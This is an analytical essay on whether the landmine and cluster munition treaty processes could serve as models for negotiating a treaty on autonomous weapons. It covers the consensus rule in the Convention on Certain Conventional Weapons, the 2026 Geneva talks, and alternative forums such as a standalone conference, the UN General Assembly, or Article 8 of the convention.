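# Nicole van Rooijen and Stop Killer Robots on the landmine and cluster munition treaties as models for a treaty on autonomous weapons

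## Why the campaign says consensus blocks a treaty

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human intervention. A drone that classifies a vehicle as a tank and strikes it without an operator's confirmation would qualify, but one whose pilot picks the target over a video link would not. States have never agreed on an official definition, and accounts differ on how widely such weapons are already used. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armed forces have deployed drones that can strike independently in a few conflict zones, though not widely. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the drones now killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, still controlled by humans, though very remotely.

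Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The CCW is a framework treaty, and most of its rules are in five protocols, which are binding agreements on particular kinds of weapon. The parties can add more protocols. They decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects.

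In many international bodies, a chair who cannot find agreement can call a vote. CCW parties cannot, as Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, so a state can block even a meeting's agenda by continuing to object. This gives any state that withholds its agreement disproportionate leverage. Løvold quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW began as an aspiration and became a requirement.

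Stop Killer Robots is the main coalition of non-governmental organisations working for a binding treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. It formed in October 2012 and now has more than 300 members, according to its *About Us* page. Several organisations on its steering committee had campaigned against landmines and cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bomblets. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the coalition until 2021, also chairs the international campaigns against both. Its advocate Mary Wareham ran Stop Killer Robots in those years. She had earlier set up the project that monitors compliance with the landmine treaty, then worked on the cluster munition treaty for Oxfam New Zealand, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*.

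Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director since January 2025, previously spent over 15 years at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Her postings included Afghanistan, Colombia and Gaza, and her last ICRC role was head of protection for Asia and the Pacific.

The coalition and its members argue from the history that many of them share. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

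1. Consensus in the CCW lets a single state stop a treaty.
2. States have twice left the CCW for that reason and come away with strong treaties, the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel landmines of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008.
3. Treaties of this kind also influence states that stay out of them.
4. Autonomous weapons are similar enough to landmines and cluster munitions for the same method to work.
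5. So the willing states should negotiate a treaty elsewhere.

Not all of these arguments can be attributed to van Rooijen. In her foreword to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, she credits a decade of CCW work with having "laid a strong foundation" and calls on states to act at the CCW's own Review Conference in November 2026. In Stop Killer Robots' *Real Stories*, a profile from her first months in the job, she asks for negotiations "as soon as possible" and names no forum. In UN News' *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant*, from May 2025, she complains that "we are not yet negotiating". In these three sources she talks about delay and the lack of binding rules, and mentions neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munition treaty. The campaign and its members are the ones who cite those treaties as precedents.

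### The talks up to September 2026

The first premise is the easiest to test, because the CCW talks have a long record. They began with informal meetings, and since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, has done most of the work. In its last three years, the group was assigned to develop a "set of elements of an instrument". This falls short of a negotiating mandate, which is a decision by states that instructs a body to negotiate a text and sets the type of text and the deadline. Delegates could therefore draft for years without any agreement that the draft would become law.

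Van Rooijen told UN News in 2025 that states were converging on a "two-tiered" approach, with prohibitions on some systems and regulations on the rest, and she called this a "huge improvement". States had still not agreed on exactly what makes a weapon autonomous or what "meaningful human control" would require in law.

In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that said they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the chair's draft, and four more joined in November, according to Stop Killer Robots. A year later the number had reached 76, Human Rights Watch reported, and 70 of those states were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. If the CCW made decisions by simple majority, the talks could have become negotiations at that point.

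The expert group agreed on a final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. On the scheduled last day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had reported that diplomats doubted there would be an agreement. The final report characterises lethal autonomous weapons systems, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But Russia and the United States, among others, had insisted on cuts. According to Human Rights Watch, these removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text was also narrowed from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. This matters to the campaign because it also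 wants rules for policing and border control, where human rights law is the main law that applies.

The Dutch government, whose diplomat chaired the group, saw the same night as a significant breakthrough. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats and arms control experts considered it the most substantial progress in more than a decade. Human Rights Watch complained that the text had been diluted but judged it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The September session is therefore evidence for a milder claim than the campaign's first premise, namely that two determined states could weaken a text most others supported, though they did not block it.

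### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW parties hold a review conference every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what would follow the expert group. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations.

In October seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol within that year. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with the question, circulated a slower version, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of the talks. Løvold (2026) describes both proposals in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Stop Killer Robots held to the one-year deadline. It also told states in advance to refuse a mandate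 for anything less than a protocol, or one with no specified outcome, saying either would be "a meaningless waste of resources".

On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to advance to negotiations on "an instrument". The five were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The vote slightly overstates the prospects for a treaty, since an instrument need not be binding. The United States and Russia had already made clear that they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. On the opening day, The Moscow Times carried a Reuters report, *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026), that both looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules.

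Disputes over procedure began the week before the conference, when two annual meetings on existing CCW protocols ended without adopting their agendas. Russia would agree to proceed only if observer organisations spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and any state could have that slot stopped when an observer became "politicised". Russia was targeting the European Union, an observer that had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. On Monday 16 November Russia blocked the conference's agenda as well. Delegates got round the veto by meeting informally all week, with observers outside the room. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, points out in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that the conference ended without formally adopting an agenda or rules of procedure, and so never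 carried out its basic job of reviewing the convention.

The United States then proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. Support for a binding treaty was also growing. At mid-week the campaign counted 98 states in favor (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened to the text after that. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the result, so its adjectives are partisan, but Rauf gives the same account of the final wording.

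By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which in UN drafting usually means that states have not agreed on the wording. Some delegations wanted "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". Others had qualified the purpose so that the new agreement would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". On Friday afternoon, the term "framework protocol" appeared on the screen. Nobody seemed sure what it meant, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols.

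During the night the pro-treaty majority made several concessions. The framework protocol became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements" and no such presumption. At about two in the morning the text, which already lacked binding force, would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

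An hour later the negotiators announced the deal. States will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028.

The change of verb probably matters less than the noun that follows it. UN committees have "elaborated" treaties before, including the 2000 convention against transnational organised crime, but that mandate named a convention as the product. Here the product could be a binding protocol, optional guidelines or a mixture, and every party can still veto any of them.

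### How far the record supports the premise

In the campaign's press release, as Løvold quotes it, van Rooijen responded that armed forces are already using the technology on the battlefield and that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". She does not mention consensus in that passage. The campaign called the result a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risks, explicitly blamed the decision rule. In the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he says that the consensus principle produced "an empty agreement" and urges frustrated states to take the issue elsewhere.

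Officials were more positive about the deal. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called it a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, stressed that all 128 states had agreed to start drafting, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament could still function. They have a point, in that the expert group previously had to develop elements of an instrument and now has to produce the instrument itself, and the decision does not rule out a protocol in 2028.

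Consensus does not always prevent new law. In 2003 the CCW's parties adopted by consensus a binding protocol on explosive remnants of war, the unexploded and abandoned munitions that fighting leaves behind. Campaigners sometimes write as if consensus had ruled out such agreements. Paul Hannon, commenting under Løvold's report, says that the CCW has achieved "nothing of substance since 1995", the year in which its parties banned blinding laser weapons. Even if the 2003 protocol is modest, it is still law. The CCW has failed to add another protocol in the 23 years since.

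So the premise holds in the sense that consensus *lets* one state stop a treaty, as November 2026 clearly showed. Formally, though, every state has the same veto. Austria or Brazil could have refused the final text just as Russia refused the earlier ones, and by the standard that Stop Killer Robots had published in October, they should have. They gave way because they feared leaving with nothing, according to a Brazilian diplomat's remarks to Politico, relayed in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026). When talks under consensus collapse, states that want rules lose whatever was on offer, while a state content with no rules loses nothing and can therefore wait. This difference explains the run of concessions better than any special skill on the Russian side.

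The record suggests that opposition went beyond one or two states. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, alongside the United States. France wanted a partly binding document, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, although both countries had joined Brazil's statement in 2025. Because Russia was certain to object, none of these governments had to show how it would have voted. A majority vote would very likely have produced a negotiating mandate, but several large military powers would have remained reluctant.

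The CCW works by consensus in practice, but Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of parties agree to call a conference on a new protocol, so the veto may be less complete than it looked in the November talks. Some who want a treaty have already stopped waiting for the CCW. On 14 November, two days before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" outside it, naming the 1997 and 2008 treaties as models.

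## How the landmine and cluster munition treaties were negotiated

The "parallel process" that Herlofson asked for has two precedents. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines took the issue out of the CCW in 1996, and others did the same with cluster munitions in 2006. Each group finished a treaty about a year and a half later. The fullest accounts come from people who took part, mainly ICRC lawyers and Human Rights Watch staff, so they are generous about the role of campaigners. Conference documents confirm most of the dates, numbers and voting rules.

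### Landmines, 1996 to 1999

The parties to the CCW used their first review conference to tighten its existing protocol on landmines. By the time the conference closed in Geneva on 3 May 1996, more than 40 states supported a total ban, but the amended protocol only restricted how armies could use the mines. Maslen and Herby (1998), who were both in the ICRC's delegation to the later negotiations, write in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that most observers thought nothing stricter was possible at the time. As the conference ended, Canada announced that it would host a meeting of pro-ban states in the autumn.

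That meeting took place in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. Canada reserved full participation for states that endorsed a draft declaration supporting a ban treaty. Fifty did, including the United States, Britain, France and Japan, and another 24, including Russia, India and Israel, came as observers. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) describes the gathering as "75 pro-ban states", which seems to include the observers and overstates the early support. In his closing speech, Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy invited every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The delegations had not expected this, and nobody had yet circulated a draft treaty.

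Austria produced one within weeks. In December the UN General Assembly urged states to complete a ban "as soon as possible", by 157 votes to none with 10 abstentions. Then came a run of meetings in 1997:

- In February, 111 governments discussed the Austrian draft in Vienna.
- In April, 121 met in Bonn to argue about verification. Some wanted inspections of the kind found in disarmament treaties, and others thought a clear prohibition mattered more.
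- In May, there was a conference in Johannesburg.
- In June, 156 states came to Brussels, and 97 of them signed a declaration that sent the draft to a final conference in Oslo and repeated the end-of-year deadline.

Only states that had signed up to the Brussels Declaration could vote in Oslo. Other states could attend as observers, as could the UN, the ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Norway, the host, proposed that delegates seek consensus and, if they failed, decide by a two-thirds majority. It took this rule from the negotiations on the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions. Maslen and Herby therefore see the Ottawa process as a return to the older way of making humanitarian law, from which the CCW's consensus practice had recently departed.

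The conference opened on 1 September 1997. The United States wanted exceptions for Korea, for anti-personnel mines inside mixed weapons systems, and for mines on a party's territory that the party did not own. Delegates debated the Korean exception at length, then refused all three. They also discussed a transition period but dropped it once it was clear that the proposed version would not persuade the United States to join. The chair, Jakob Selebi of South Africa, finished ahead of schedule without calling a vote, and the conference adopted the treaty on 18 September. The treaty bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Parties have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years, with possible extensions, to clear mined land.

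That December, 121 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. Histories often give the number as 122, which includes Kenya, but the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, the United Nations' official record of the treaty's status, dates Kenya's signature to 5 December. The fortieth ratification came on 16 September 1998, and the treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999.

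### Cluster munitions, 2006 to 2011

The CCW's 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war dealt with clearing up after a conflict, but not with the area that a cluster munition covers at the moment of attack. Israel's heavy use of the weapons in Lebanon in the summer of 2006 made that gap harder to ignore. That November, six states (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden) asked the CCW's review conference for a mandate to negotiate. According to Human Rights Watch (2006), thirty states supported negotiations by the end of the conference, and those that rejected the proposal included Australia, China, India, Japan, Pakistan, Russia, Britain and the United States.

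The events that followed look a lot like those of November 2026. Britain proposed a weaker text that called for another year of expert discussions on explosive remnants of war, with a "particular focus" on cluster munitions. The conference adopted it because no other proposal had consensus. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings, reported at the time that Mexico called the mandate inadequate but said it did not want to block consensus "as done by some delegations".

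On 17 November 2006, the last day of the CCW talks, Norway announced that it would hold a conference in Oslo to start work on a separate treaty. The American delegate said that his government was disappointed and would support an instrument on cluster munitions only inside the CCW. Australia's delegate insisted that any agreement had to include the major producers and users. Both statements are in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting* (2008).

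Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, invited countries "prepared to develop a new legally binding international instrument" to the Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions. He said the initiative did not exclude further discussion in the CCW, so a government could accept without abandoning that forum. The text is in Human Rights Watch's *Norwegian Invitation to the Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions* (2006).

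Forty-nine states came to Oslo in February 2007, and all but Japan, Poland and Romania endorsed the final declaration, Swissinfo reported. The 46 included France, Germany and Britain, which all used or produced cluster munitions. The Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Declaration* (2007) committed the 46 states to conclude, by 2008, a treaty prohibiting cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". It did not specify which cluster munitions those were, so a government that hoped to keep some of its stock could sign in good faith. This postponed the hardest argument to the end of the negotiations.

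More than 100 states joined the following rounds in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. Regional meetings also took place, including one in Belgrade for states affected by the weapons. The Wellington meeting ended in February 2008 with a declaration that forwarded a draft to Dublin, where the final conference began on 19 May. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document* (2008) lists 107 participating states and 20 observers. Australia, Britain and Japan, three of the eight governments that had rejected a mandate in 2006, were now full participants.

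Some of them were still unconvinced, and Britain alone submitted 13 proposals to change the draft. In the second week, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would help to "break the log jam" and accept a ban, according to The Daily Star's *Cluster Bombs Ban text agreed after British move*. Delegates agreed on the text on 28 May and adopted it by acclamation two days later.

The political scientist Erickson points out in *Changing History* that the cluster munition treaty bans these weapons completely but defines them narrowly. It allows newer designs with more accurate targeting and electronic self-destruct mechanisms, which states with advanced arms industries could develop. Erickson regards this as a real concession compared with the landmine treaty, and one that made signing easier for some sceptical governments.

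The convention opened for signature in Oslo on 3 December 2008 and entered into force on 1 August 2010, after 30 ratifications. Meanwhile, the CCW continued to work on its own protocol, with the United States as its main promoter. The draft that reached the November 2011 review conference would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones under certain conditions. About fifty states, many of them parties to the 2008 convention, objected that this would legitimize weapons the convention had outlawed, and the conference ended without an agreement. The CCW still has no rules specific to cluster munitions.

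On that occasion, supporters of a ban were the ones who refused consensus. They could do so because they already had a treaty and would lose nothing if the talks collapsed. Austria and Brazil had no treaty to fall back on in November 2026.

### How the two processes prevented delay

Both processes started right after a CCW meeting failed. Until then, a government that wanted to wait could always say that the CCW needed more time. Canada and Norway made their announcements on the closing day, when the disappointed delegations were still in the same building and had no other result to take home.

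A small group of states then drafted each treaty. Austria wrote the landmine text and revised it between meetings. For cluster munitions, Norway worked with Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. This core group rewrote the draft after each conference and kept brackets out of it, whereas in the CCW any party can put brackets around any phrase, as the November 2026 talks showed. Five of the seven states that proposed in October 2026 a one-year negotiation on autonomous weapons had belonged to the core group on landmines, cluster munitions or both: Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand.

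The declarations probably saved the most time. A state had to accept the aim of a ban before it could take part in the final negotiations, so nobody could spend them arguing about whether to have a treaty, as the CCW's parties did in November 2026. States with doubts could still attend as observers, or they could sign the declaration later and join the negotiations. Japan, which had declined the Oslo Declaration in 2007, joined the cluster munition negotiations this way.

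Public deadlines kept the landmine and cluster munition talks from being extended indefinitely. Axworthy's speech left landmine negotiators 14 months until the signing ceremony. The Oslo Declaration allowed less than two years for a cluster munition treaty, and its signatories finished negotiating in 15 months. CCW expert groups, by contrast, can have their mandates renewed for as long as no party objects, and the autonomous weapons group's mandate has been renewed this way for years. The 2028 deadline in its new mandate is only for delivering a report.

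The voting rules removed the veto. Delegates at the Dublin Diplomatic Conference had to try for general agreement first. If that failed, the president could recommend a vote, which required two-thirds of the states present and voting on matters of substance and a simple majority on matters of procedure. The conference adopted its agenda and rules on the first day, and because procedural matters needed only a simple majority, one state could not have stopped it from doing so, the way Russia did in Geneva in 2026.

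Delegations never used the two-thirds rule to vote on the text of either treaty. Human Rights Watch argues that the possibility of a vote made them more willing to compromise. That is plausible but hard to show, because the entry declarations had already kept out the governments most likely to object. The best evidence comes from Oslo in 1997, where the United States argued hard for exceptions, failed to get them, and could not block the treaty. Under a consensus rule, it could have blocked the treaty if it had been willing to stand alone.

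Campaigners and survivors attended the negotiations for both treaties. An American negotiator complained that the landmine talks had been "a free for all", with campaigners sitting at the table next to delegations. At the cluster munition talks, civil society groups had nearly the same standing as states but could not formally propose wording or adopt the text. Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian deminer who lost all four limbs to a cluster munition in 2000, attended the first Oslo meeting and spoke at the opening of the Dublin talks.

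Campaigners' presence made it harder for a government to stall unobserved, and their legal and technical experts could answer claims that would otherwise have needed another round of study. But they probably don't deserve much of the credit for how quickly the treaties were negotiated. Their influence is clearest in the treaties' contents. For example, the Brussels Declaration did not mention help for mine victims. The final landmine treaty does, and its clause on the social and economic reintegration of survivors began as a proposal by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

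### What Human Rights Watch and Docherty conclude

*An Agenda for Action* is the main attempt to turn this history into advice on autonomous weapons. Bonnie Docherty, a senior researcher at Human Rights Watch who also teaches at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, wrote it with a group of students. It examines the landmine and cluster munition treaties along with the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, whose negotiations the General Assembly started. It identifies four features of successful negotiations: a common purpose, decisions by vote, a clear deadline, and the inclusion of many kinds of states and organisations. Human Rights Watch recommends that states begin a process with these features as soon as possible, on their own or through the General Assembly.

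Docherty made a shorter version of the argument in Just Security (2023), for the fifteenth anniversary of the cluster munition treaty. She argues that states should first decide what kind of agreement they want and then pick a forum that can produce it. In her view, they have instead been letting the CCW's limits determine how ambitious they can be.

The advice fits the record of the two processes well, but all three of its cases are successes. Neither text examines a standalone process that attracted few states or failed over disagreements about definitions. Such a case would show more about which of the four features matter and how much risk a sponsor takes.

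Docherty's advice also comes late by the standard of the earlier campaigns. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, compared the timing in *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, published in World Politics Review after the CCW's 2021 review conference. The landmine and cluster munition campaigns each left the CCW after one failed review conference. Campaigners on autonomous weapons had by then stayed through two, in 2016 and 2021, and the 2026 review conference is the third.

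The contrast is slightly overstated. Human Rights Watch had called for a halt to the use of cluster munitions in 1999, seven years before the Oslo process, and the 2016 conference came only two years after talks on autonomous weapons began. Even so, those talks have now lasted more than twelve years.

Carpenter did not think the time spent in the CCW had been wasted, because campaigners use it to find sympathetic diplomats and build a coalition, and its failures help persuade those governments to go elsewhere. The growth in support since then fits this account. Carpenter also predicted that the next time governments met about a treaty, "it won't be in Geneva", but they met there again within months. No state has yet launched separate treaty negotiations, as Canada did for landmines and Norway did for cluster munitions.

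### What the two cases leave unproven

Carpenter said the missing ingredient for a treaty on autonomous weapons was a government with "deep enough pockets" to host and sustain the talks. The landmine and cluster munition processes each had several such governments. Norway paid for delegates from poorer countries to attend the cluster munition meetings, through a scheme the UN Development Programme helped run, and Ireland covered the cost of preparing the final treaty in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. This history shows what willing states can do once a sponsor has come forward, but it gives little guidance on how to find one.

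The landmine treaty also had a simpler aim. Its supporters wanted parties to give up a whole class of weapon "under any circumstances", which made exceptions easy to recognise and refuse. Deciding exactly what to ban was harder with cluster munitions, and negotiators were still working on it in the final fortnight. The proposed treaty on autonomous weapons would prohibit some systems and regulate the others, so its negotiators would have to agree on which systems to prohibit and what states must do about the rest.

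China, Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. Erickson notes that the landmine ban was popular and the mines had little strategic value, so the large states that opposed it in 1997 did not try very hard to stop it. Campaigners have long treated the three countries' absence as a point in the method's favour. In February 2007, when the cluster munition talks had barely started, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told reporters that anyone who doubted a treaty was possible without those three should "look at the land mine treaty", as News on 6 reported. Fifteen months later, states adopted the cluster munition treaty without them. Both cases show that willing states can finish a treaty without the major military powers, though this achieves less than getting those powers to accept its rules.

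## Where an autonomous weapons treaty could be negotiated instead

Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have three ways around the veto that blocked a negotiating mandate in Geneva. A few of them could call their own conference, as Canada and Norway did. The UN General Assembly could vote to open negotiations. Or a majority of CCW parties could call a conference on a new protocol under Article 8 of the convention.

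| | Standalone process | General Assembly | Article 8 of the CCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Any government willing to host | UN members, by vote | 65 of the 128 CCW parties |
| Who takes part | States that accept the invitation, usually after endorsing its aim | All UN members | All states, including those outside the CCW |
| What vote adopts the text | The conference decides (two-thirds in 1997 and 2008, if consensus failed) | The Assembly or the conference decides | Unclear, possibly consensus |
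| Who can block it | No single state | No single state, if members are prepared to vote | Possibly any state |

### A conference called by willing states

A standalone process needs a government to make an offer like the one Axworthy made in 1996. The seven states behind the one-year proposal of October 2026 are the first candidates. Other states have hosted conferences on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2023) listed meetings that year in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, and Trinidad and Tobago, with another planned in the Philippines. Austria held one in April 2024. Participants at these conferences discussed a treaty but did not negotiate one.

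Two lists from the autumn of 2025 give a better idea of which states might go further. Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* reproduces the list of 42 states behind Brazil's September statement, and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists the sponsors of that year's General Assembly resolution. Sixteen states are on both lists, including Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Sierra Leone and Switzerland. Norway is only on the first and Canada is on neither, so the two governments that launched the earlier processes are not the obvious hosts this time, although the Norwegian Red Cross would like Norway to host.

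A host that followed the earlier model would set a public deadline, propose a two-thirds voting rule and ask states to endorse a declaration of aims. It could start with more text than Austria had in 1996 by taking the CCW expert group's September 2026 report and restoring what Russia and the United States had insisted on cutting.

The declaration would be harder to write than the one for landmines, since states disagree about what meaningful human control requires. The sponsors could leave the term undefined, as the Oslo Declaration did with "unacceptable harm", but states would then have the same argument at the final conference, with less time to settle it.

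The main uncertainty is how many states would take part. The 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations "within the CCW", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Their number had grown to 76 a year later, but a host could not assume that all 76 would come to a conference elsewhere. It would not need them all, at least at first, because only 50 states endorsed the declaration in Ottawa in 1996 and 46 endorsed the one in Oslo in 2007. About two-thirds of the 76 would be enough to match either number. In *Encadrement des robots tueurs*, an analysis for the Brussels research centre GRIP, Bannenberg (2022) expected that a treaty made outside the CCW would attract fewer states than the CCW itself has. He still favoured negotiating outside it, and suggested that a government begin with a conference of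 states that already share the intention to negotiate.

### Negotiations opened by the General Assembly

The General Assembly can convene a treaty conference by passing a resolution, and every UN member can take part. Bannenberg names two precedents, the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 and the nuclear ban treaty of 2017, which used different voting rules.

The UN General Assembly chose to have the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional weapons, negotiated by consensus. A conference in July 2012 ended without agreement, and at a second one, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text on 28 March 2013. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, including those of China and Russia.

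Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise take their text to the General Assembly if Russia blocks a protocol in 2028. The CCW is not an Assembly conference, but neither was the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body that works by consensus, where India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996. Australia then brought that text to the Assembly, which adopted it. This method works only if delegates have more or less finished the text, and any concessions they made while hoping for consensus stay in it.

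The negotiations for the nuclear ban treaty avoided this problem by allowing votes from the start. In December 2016 the Assembly decided, by 113 votes to 35 with 13 abstentions, to hold a conference on prohibiting nuclear weapons. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could adopt the text. The conference met for about four weeks in all and adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017, by 122 votes to 1 with 1 abstention. The nuclear-armed states stayed away, so they did not block the treaty, but they did not join it either.

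Support for a similar resolution on autonomous weapons looks strong. The campaign counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument in August 2026, more than the 113 that voted to open the nuclear talks. But states asked for much less in the four resolutions they have passed on the subject since 2023. The votes below are from the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, which sends its decisions to the full Assembly.

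| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the UN Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | That the CCW complete its draft elements, "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW advance to negotiations on "an instrument" |

The 2023 figures come from WILPF UK's *Excellent News! First UN resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems has Passed*. Klare reports in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that the full Assembly approved the 2024 resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

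These majorities are large partly because the resolutions asked for little, and a government could vote for all four and still oppose negotiations in New York. Stop Killer Robots complained in *CCW Annual Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 13-15 November 2024* (2024) that a few states, most of them interested in developing the weapons, had kept a negotiating mandate out of that year's resolution. The 2025 resolution did not provide for another round of consultations and only encouraged "further exchanges". The 2026 resolution left the matter with the CCW three weeks before the Review Conference.

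Opposition has also grown. In December 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre lists China, India, Israel, Turkey, Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states among those that abstained. The United States was in neither group, but by October 2026 both it and Israel were voting against. A resolution that opened negotiations would probably still pass, but a European sponsor could not count on the votes of its eastern neighbours.

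### The New York consultations and van Rooijen's case for them

The consultations that states agreed to in 2024 took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Officials from 96 countries attended, including at least two dozen countries that had not joined the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). More than 60 UN members are outside the convention, and many of them came even though the meeting could not make decisions.

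Van Rooijen's task when she spoke on the first day was to summarise 29 submissions to the Secretary-General from the Red Cross, regional organisations, civil society, scientists and industry. In her text, Stop Killer Robots' *Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SG's report on Autonomous Weapons* (2025), she ends by calling for a treaty that prohibits and regulates autonomous weapons, but she does not say where states should negotiate it.

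Van Rooijen was more specific in *SWITZERLAND*, a June interview with the civil society alliance CIVICUS. She favoured the General Assembly because all states take part in it, including many in the global south that do not belong to the CCW, but she said the two forums should work "in tandem".

Her argument is about who takes part in the negotiations, whereas the usual argument from the landmine and cluster munition treaties is about avoiding a veto. These aims can favor different forums. A standalone conference avoids the veto, but its sponsors choose whom to invite and on what terms. The General Assembly admits every UN member, including Russia and the United States, which could argue and propose amendments for as long as the rules allow. For a government in West Africa or the Caribbean that expects to face these weapons but not to build them, taking part may matter more than avoiding a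 veto.

Human Rights Watch also argues that the CCW has looked narrowly at military, legal and technological questions under the law of armed conflict, while the Assembly can consider human rights and ethics as well. That broader scope would help the campaign get rules for policing and border control.

### A majority conference under Article 8

Article 8 of the CCW would let states start negotiating a treaty within the convention without consensus. Any party can propose a protocol on a category of weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. The UN Secretary-General, as the convention's depositary, then asks all the parties whether they want a conference and must convene one if a majority agrees. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, a Stop Killer Robots briefing from August 2026, presents this as the fallback if the Review Conference could not agree on a mandate.

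With 128 parties, a majority is 65. According to the briefing, 66 parties were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. By early September the number was 70, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). That leaves a margin of five. A party that does not reply counts in practice as a no, because the majority is of all parties, not just those that reply.

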